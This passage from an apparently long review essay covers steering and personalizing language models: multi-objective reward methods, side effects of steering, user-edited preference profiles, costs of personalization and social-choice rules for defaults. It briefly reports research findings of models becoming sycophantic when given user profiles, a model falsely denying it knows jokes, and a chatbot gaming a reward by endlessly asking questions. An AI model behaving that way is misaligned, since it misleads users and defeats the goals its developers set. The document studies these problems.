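Weighted sums can select a better compromise, such as one that scores 0.6 on both qualities, which would win whenever both weights were between 0.4 and 0.6. The problem affects compromises that score worse than a mixture of the extremes. A model that gave the blunt response half the time and the soothing one the other half would average 0.5 on each quality. That looks better than the compromise's 0.4, but every person would get a response that entirely lacks one of the qualities they wanted, and tests that report only average scores can't detect this.

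The proof that rewarded soups are optimal has the same limitation, because Rame and colleagues assume that each user's reward is a weighted sum of the training rewards.

Other rules do select the compromise. Judging each response by its lower score gives the three responses 0, 0 and 0.4. Under the ideal-point model described earlier, if a person's ideal is 0.5 on both qualities, the compromise is by far the closest of the three. A *SteerLM* user could request 4 for both frankness and comfort. In a reward basis, a developer could add "the lower of the two scores" as a third function, so two qualities may require three functions.

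Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* that a single weighted sum can ignore conflicts between objectives. They treat the objectives as players in a game. At each step, every objective offers the model an incentive to write certain tokens, and the user's weights limit the size of that incentive. Each objective gains when the model writes tokens it scores highly, but the incentives it offers are subtracted from that gain. The system calculates an equilibrium, in which no objective can do better by changing only its own offer.

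However, Chen and colleagues prove that the equilibrium still maximizes the user's weighted sum of scores, minus two penalties, one for moving away from the original model and one for making any option much rarer than it was. Suppose the options are the three responses above, and the original model is equally likely to produce each. The penalties then apply equally to all three, and one of the others always has a higher weighted score than the compromise, so the compromise can't become the most likely response. The penalties only prevent it from becoming very rare.

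### Side effects

Steering along one axis often moves a response along others. Chang and colleagues tested this by asking models to rewrite 64 texts, with 32 different goals for each. Every goal was to change three of four properties (reading difficulty, formality, length and vocabulary variety) and keep the fourth the same.

The measure of side effects was the share of a model's movement at right angles to the requested direction. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median of 0.72. This is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual one, so the two were typically about 46 degrees apart. Larger models were better at changing a text by the right amount, but their side effects were only slightly smaller.

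Models also tended to change reading difficulty and formality together, making a text more formal when asked to make it harder to read. The two don't have to change together, since difficulty is measured by the length of words and sentences, and formality by the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Llama's median error was 0.40 when a request changed both properties in the same direction and 0.54 when it changed them in opposite directions. Difficult but casual writing is therefore harder to get than difficult, formal writing.

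More detailed prompts, including instructions to change nothing else, didn't solve the problem. Generating several rewrites and keeping the best one helped. The best of four rewrites from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a lower median error (0.404) than a single rewrite from GPT-4.1 (0.429). But each further doubling of the number of rewrites lowered the error by 0.03 at most, so even small further gains require many more rewrites.

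Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the small Llama model on requests to change either reading difficulty or formality. Its average error fell from 0.30 to 0.12, but side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. Before training, the model had copied 13% of the texts unchanged, and an unchanged text has no side effects.

They also report that training narrowed the gap in side effects between requests to change both properties in opposite directions and requests to change them in the same direction, from 0.114 to 0.005. They take this as a sign that the model had learned to control the two properties more independently. But the gap closed mostly because side effects on the easier requests rose from 0.216 to 0.322. On the harder requests, side effects fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

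Training can also damage a model's ability to move the other way along the same axis. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used dilemmas in which people can hold opposite preferences, such as taking risks or avoiding them. The researchers told a model which preference to follow, then checked whether it picked a matching option. The table shows a small Qwen model's accuracy.

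| Training | One preference | The opposite preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 64% |
| Examples of the first preference only | 85% | 35% |
| Examples of the opposite preference only | 34% | 86% |
| Both preferences on the same dilemmas | 88% | 82% |

Training on one preference made this model much worse at following the other, even when explicitly told to. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved on both preferences after training on only one. Training on both sides of the same dilemmas gave the best average accuracy for all three models in the study, which suggests that developers need examples from both ends of an axis.

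Side effects can also involve qualities that nobody measures. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that making a model less harmful can make it less helpful, which developers can detect because they test for both. Other changes could easily go unnoticed. For example, none of the seven attributes in *SteerLM* would show that the humor setting had led the model to falsely deny knowing any jokes.

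### Letting people correct their own position

Users may not know what weights to choose, as *LoRe* points out, so a system usually has to infer them. *From Weights to Words* tests whether people can read these inferences and correct them. In one experiment, 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas, and in another, 449 chose between films. The system used each person's 20 choices to estimate their position on ten named axes, such as privacy for the dilemmas and emotional depth for the films.

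The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions:

- **Choices only:** participants saw no inferences.
- **Keep or remove:** after each choice, they saw three statements about what the choice implied, and could keep or remove each one.
- **Five levels:** they could change each statement to any of five levels, from wanting to skip something to loving it.

The system averages a person's corrections to get a position θ̄ on the ten axes. It then fits the user weights θ to the choices, with a penalty of (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖² for moving away from that position. The constant μ determines how much the corrections count relative to the choices.

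Corrections can supply much more information than choices. Twenty choices between two options carry at most 20 bits, enough to distinguish four settings on each of ten axes. Keeping or removing three statements with each choice can add three bits per choice, and setting three levels can add almost seven.

The table shows the change in held-out accuracy, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
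|---|---|---|
| Named axes instead of random ones, choices only | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Keep or remove, compared with ignoring the corrections | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Five levels, compared with ignoring the corrections | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Corrections improved predictions in three of the four cases, and the small drop in the fourth, films, was consistent with no effect. They helped most after a few choices, when the system had the least data on the person. The five-level version didn't always do better, even though it can carry more information.

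As with PReF's win over GPT-4o, the gain from named axes doesn't show that participants differed in their preferences. If nearly everyone prefers honest actions, an honesty axis will predict people's choices better than a random axis, even if everyone gives honesty the same weight.

Participants also compared two descriptions of their preferences, one that used their corrections and one that didn't. On average, they preferred the corrected description in both experiments and both versions, including the keep-or-remove version for films, where corrections didn't improve predictions. People may have recognized their own edits, or described the films they would like to enjoy rather than the ones they choose.

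This difference could be useful for an AI model. Someone might remove the statement "likes flattery" and still pick flattering responses, as PRISM participants tended to do. Using the correction would make predictions of that person's choices less accurate, but it might produce a model they would rather have.

The researchers haven't yet tried such corrections with AI responses. They extracted 15 named axes, including conciseness, structure and emotional resonance, from a set of responses, but these captured only 6% of the variation in the responses' embeddings. The ten axes for moral dilemmas captured 15%. The low coverage may not matter if people don't care about most of the variation. But the response axes also overlapped more. On average, the other 14 axes predicted 46% of the variation along each axis, compared with 12% for the dilemmas. A user who corrected one of these axes would therefore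 often change the rewards for other qualities too.

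## If many dimensions matter, what can steering still do?

Steering a model along a few axes can also change qualities that none of the axes measure. One small change may not matter, but these qualities can keep getting worse during long training. Developers can reduce this risk by steering with words, which need no fixed list of axes, or by personalizing only a few features and choosing one default for the rest.

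### What happens to the qualities left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when pursuing only part of what a person values leaves that person worse off. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The person gives an AI system a goal that includes only some of these attributes, and the system maximizes that goal.

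Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four scores. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the scores can total at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designers put only those two in the goal.

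Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and no score can fall below 0. The squares of the scores add up to 100, and the true value is 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the true value rises at first, reaching 20 when all four scores are 5. But the system can still increase revenue and engagement, so it continues until they reach 7.1 and the other two scores fall to 0. The true value is then 14.1, less than at the start.

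The same thing happens with any incomplete goal of this kind. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the system can lower it and use the freed resources to raise something in the goal. So if the system settles anywhere, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss has no limit if pushing any attribute further eventually becomes either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

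AI responses fit these assumptions only partly. Accuracy and clarity often improve together, people prefer a moderate length to the greatest possible length, and developers usually penalize a model for moving far from its starting point. But qualities do compete for space. In a 200-word answer, a sentence of reassurance can take the place of a warning.

The result also matters for counting dimensions, since a quality may look unimportant in today's data only because today's models have enough of it. Suppose every candidate response in a dataset is honest. Honesty then can't help predict which response people choose, and a developer may leave it out of the reward basis. Training on the remaining qualities could make the model less honest, and people would then care about honesty a great deal.

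Even a complete list of dimensions may not be enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the system is rewarded for the right goal but also, slightly, for a step toward it. The system can then earn the most reward by repeating that step forever. For instance, a chatbot rewarded slightly for asking clarifying questions might keep asking them and never answer.

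Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose three remedies:

- **Keep the omitted attributes fixed.** Any gain in the system's goal is then a real gain. But the system has to avoid affecting a long and mostly unknown list of things, and it may have little room to improve. In the example, diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the 100 units, so nothing can get better.
- **Keep updating the goal.** At each stage, the person picks the attributes that would add the most value for the resources they use. This guarantees improvement only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.
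- **Do both.** At each stage, the system trades the attribute that adds the least value for the one that adds the most, and keeps the others fixed. This leads to the best possible outcome.

In the example, combining the remedies takes two stages. First, trading diversity for revenue brings both to 5 and the total to 18. Then trading well-being for engagement brings the total to 20. So four axes can be adjusted two at a time, if somebody knows which two matter at each stage.

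### Steering with words

A written instruction can refer to any quality that has a name, including one that nobody thought of before training. Developers can write principles for all users, as in constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow them. Users can write instructions for a single request, or a system can keep a description of each user and give it to the model.

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such a description reveals about a person's judgments. One language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a "value profile", a short account of the values that might explain them. A second model read the profile and predicted the person's other ratings. For comparison, the researchers also trained versions of the second model that received the original ratings, the person's demographics, or no information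 about the person.

They measured information by how much it reduced prediction error, using an error measure that also penalizes misplaced confidence. For example, if the error is 1.00 with no information, 0.80 with the original ratings and 0.85 with the profile, the profile keeps 0.15 / 0.20 = 75% of the usable information. On all four of their large datasets, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70%. Demographics usually added little, except in a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation was highly predictive.

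The 70% is a share of what the model could learn from a person's ratings, not of everything that makes the person different. The four datasets cover political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments. In the moral judgments dataset, the "raters" are named values, rights and duties rather than people. Sorensen and colleagues also tested PRISM, their only dataset about chatbot preferences, but it provided only 8,000 ratings and the results were too noisy for firm conclusions.

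They then replaced individual profiles with a few shared ones. Assigning each person to one of two profiles kept 60% of the information for toxicity and 51% for political opinions. On both topics, eight profiles did about as well as a separate profile for everyone. For toxicity, the two profiles mostly separated people who tolerate offensive language from people who don't. A few profiles worked less well for hate speech and moral judgments. Eight profiles could reflect just one dimension, if they are points along a single axis, or three, if they are the combinations of three yes-or-no differences.

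People can read and edit a written profile more easily than a list of numbers. *SteerEval* (2026) found that recommendation systems that use written profiles generally respond appropriately when people edit them. But a profile inferred from ratings is still a guess, because different values can lead to the same ratings. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that people may not want a system to infer their values.

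A model may not follow a good description well. In the experiment on opposite preferences described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that three small models, given a detailed description of the preference but no fine-tuning, picked a matching option only 52–66% of the time. Larger models probably follow descriptions better, but *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) cites evidence that even frontier models do not reliably track a user's preferences during a conversation.

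The effect of a prompt can also depend on language. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used prompts that favoured either government power or individual rights. Claude Sonnet 4's answers changed little in English but varied much more in the other languages tested. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds that prompts may have a limited range for groups that the training data underrepresents or stereotypes.

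Simple instructions did better in the newest test. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used about 115,000 Chatbot Arena votes to estimate how much tastes vary. They simulated 100 users with tastes drawn from these estimates and turned each user's strongest style preferences into at most four instructions, such as a request for concise answers or tables. Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered 100 prompts with and without the instructions.

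The steered response had a predicted win rate of 68% for its intended user and 49% for the average user. A general improvement in quality would have raised both figures, so the gap is evidence that steering tailored the response to that user. PReF's trial with 28 volunteers lacked this kind of evidence. Almost all of the gain came from links, emoji, tables and length. Links alone accounted for 42% of the gain, although the model rewards a link whether or not it works.

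No real person judged the steered responses. Fradkin and colleagues scored them using the same estimated tastes they had used to write the instructions. They also treated each vote as independent, so some of the apparent differences between people may partly reflect one person wanting different things at different times. The simulation gave the system each user's exact tastes. When the system used tastes learned from 40 choices instead, steering kept 63% of the gain. In PRISM-X, by contrast, real users liked the generic model more than models prompted with a description of the user.

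These results don't give a count of dimensions either. Fradkin and colleagues modeled 17 individual tastes (13 for features of the response, three for attributes of the AI model and one for accuracy) but assumed that they all vary independently. If people who like tables also tend to like bold text, the true number of dimensions is smaller than 17.

### The cost of a detailed profile

A longer description covers more dimensions, but it also gives the model more information it can misuse. To measure this, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced a test framework called PRISK in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. They gave 13 models a profile of the user, records of earlier conversations, both or neither. The profile had ten attributes, including age, economic status, health, emotional state and preferences.

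PRISK measures three problems. The first row of the table covers questions unrelated to the user, and an AI judge scored how well responses avoided needless personal details. For the second row, the researchers collected about 20 possible answers to each request for advice, marked which would be useful to a particular person, and calculated the share that the response included. For the third row, a judge scored how well the model avoided shifting its answer toward the user's opinions. Higher scores are better, and the figures are averages over the 13 models.

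| Measure (0–100) | No personal information | Past conversations | Profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids irrelevant personal details | 100 | 95 | 51 | 54 |
| Includes useful options | 81 | 55 | 43 | 40 |
| Resists sycophancy | 87 | 67 | 31 | 25 |

With both kinds of information, the scores fell by 46, 42 and 62 points. The profile caused most of the decline. Models varied widely on irrelevant details. With both kinds of information, GPT-5.4-mini still scored 96.5, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6. But every model included far fewer useful options and became much more sycophantic. The options that models left out also depended on the user's gender, age and physical health, in ways that matched social stereotypes.

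PRISK is a stress test, so ordinary conversations would probably show smaller effects. Wang and colleagues chose questions that a model could answer without knowing the user, then added past conversations on related subjects that it might use anyway. A drop in the second row isn't always bad, since someone asking for advice may prefer five well-chosen suggestions to 15 useful ones. Six people checked a sample of the automated judgments and agreed with 84–90% of them. People's ratings of how useful the responses were did not consistently rise or fall with the measured problems.

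The sycophancy result is harder to excuse as good personalization. When the researchers reversed the preference in a user's profile, 94.8% of responses switched to the opposite side. So the profile determined which view the model supported, even though the questions were meant to have a neutral answer.

Telling a model to first consider whether it needed the personal information mainly helped it leave out irrelevant details. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on that measure rose from 15.6 to 91.0. Its score on useful options rose only from 30.6 to 38.9, compared with 83.0 when it had no personal information. Evidently, a model can stop mentioning a user's job or health and still give narrower advice because of them.

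### Personalizing only some features

These drawbacks suggest letting users control some features, such as format, while keeping others, such as factual accuracy, the same for everyone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a similar remedy, in which the omitted attributes are kept fixed.

Format is a good candidate for steering because people disagree about it and mistakes do little harm. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that a table makes a response slightly more attractive on average, yet 42% of users would rather not have one. People are almost evenly divided on emoji, which 46% dislike. Movva and colleagues found that people disagree most about lists and paragraphs. A user who gets an unwanted table notices immediately and can ask for prose, and a system can learn this preference without storing anything about the person's health or religion.

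Accuracy is different, because a user may not notice an error. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that accuracy is the quality that affects choices most, and that 16% of Arena users give it no weight. That 16% could partly reflect mistakes by the AI judge that scored accuracy, and people who overlook errors would not necessarily choose to receive them. Agreement with the user's opinions is also a poor candidate for steering, because people notice it and often reward it, so a system that learns from their choices will tend to agree with them more.

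Changing an answer's format can also change its content. Shortening an answer can remove an important exception, and a casual tone can change how serious a warning sounds. Developers would have to test whether a format change leaves the facts and warnings intact, much as Chang and colleagues measured side effects.

A rule that allowed only format to vary would also exclude differences people care about deeply, such as whether someone grieving wants religious comfort. A model could still give that comfort when a user asks for it, without inferring from a profile that every answer should be religious. Users would have to do more work by asking, but only the answers where they want religious comfort would change.

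### Choosing a default for everyone

Any feature that a system doesn't personalize needs a default. If people differ along only one axis, majority voting gives a clear answer. Suppose five people's ideal answer lengths are 50, 100, 150, 400 and 800 words, and their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal in either direction. The median, 150 words, beats every other length, because the people who want 50, 100 and 150 words prefer it to anything longer, and those who want 150, 400 and 800 prefer it to anything shorter.

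Duncan Black proved this in 1948. The average, 300 words, would lose to the median by three votes to two. The average is also easier to manipulate. If the person who wants 800 words claims to want 8,000, the average rises to 1,740 words, but the median stays at 150.

With two or more axes, there is usually no default that beats every other. Charles Plott worked out in 1967 how rare such a default is, and *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) explains the condition it must meet. Everyone, except perhaps one person whose ideal is the default itself, must be able to be paired off with someone who wants to move the default in exactly the opposite direction. A slight change in one person's ideal can break this symmetry.

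Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara care about a response's length and formality, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ideal (length, formality) scores are (0, 0) for Ana, (10, 0) for Ben and (5, 8) for Cara. Each prefers whichever default is closer to their ideal. The table shows the distance from each person's ideal to three possible defaults.

| Default (length, formality) | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
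| P (5, 0) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Q (4, 1) | 4.1 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| R (8, 5) | 9.4 | 5.4 | 4.2 |

Ana and Cara prefer Q to P, Ben and Cara prefer R to Q, and Ana and Ben prefer P to R. The three people's ideals form a triangle. If a default isn't on the side between two people's ideals, both of them prefer some point on that side because it is closer to their ideals. No point lies on all three sides, so whatever the default is, two of the three people prefer another.

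McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any point to almost any other, even one that everybody likes less than an available alternative. A company that replaced its default whenever most users preferred a new version could therefore, in principle, end up with a default that every user likes less than the original. Feld, Grofman and Miller reply that votes move toward the centre much more easily than away from it, so plausible sequences of votes will probably end near the centre.

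Several other rules can still pick a default, but each has a drawback. One rule, which Shepsle (1979) considers in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, is to decide one dimension at a time. In the example, the median length is 5 and the median formality is 0, which gives P. But the result depends on the choice of axes. If the three people vote on "length plus formality" and "length minus formality" instead, the medians are 10 and 0, which gives (5, 5). Preference data can't determine which axes are right, so under this rule the default everyone gets depends on a convention.

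A developer could also require more than a simple majority to change the default. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which no alternative can win 64% of the vote against the average person's favourite, however many axes there are. The conditions limit how people's ideals are spread, and they rule out a population split into separate camps.

Feld and Grofman discuss using the Borda count when no majority winner exists. It gives each option points according to its place in people's rankings. With two points for first place and one for second, P, Q and R tie at three points each. Borda can also choose a different option when a majority winner does exist. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Red wins with seven points to blue's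 six, although three of the five people like blue best. Pooled reward models also rank responses by Borda count, so ordinary training can favour a response that isn't the majority's choice.

*Jackpot!* proposes a maximal lottery, which picks among the alternatives at random, with probabilities chosen so that none of them would beat the draw on balance. P, Q and R each get a probability of one-third. This treats the three people equally, but users may not want a chatbot whose default style is random.

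Finally, a developer could consider how strongly people feel. Q has the smallest total distance from the three ideals, 17.3 compared with 18.0 for P and 19.1 for R, and the worst-off person under Q is also closer to their ideal than the worst-off person under P or R. But adding up distances assumes that one unit of distance bothers Ana, Ben and Cara equally, and their votes can't show whether it does. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) cites Arrow's 1951 theorem, which implies that no method of combining rankings avoids every such problem. With three or more options, one person must have complete control under any method that always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences and compares two options only by how people rank those two.
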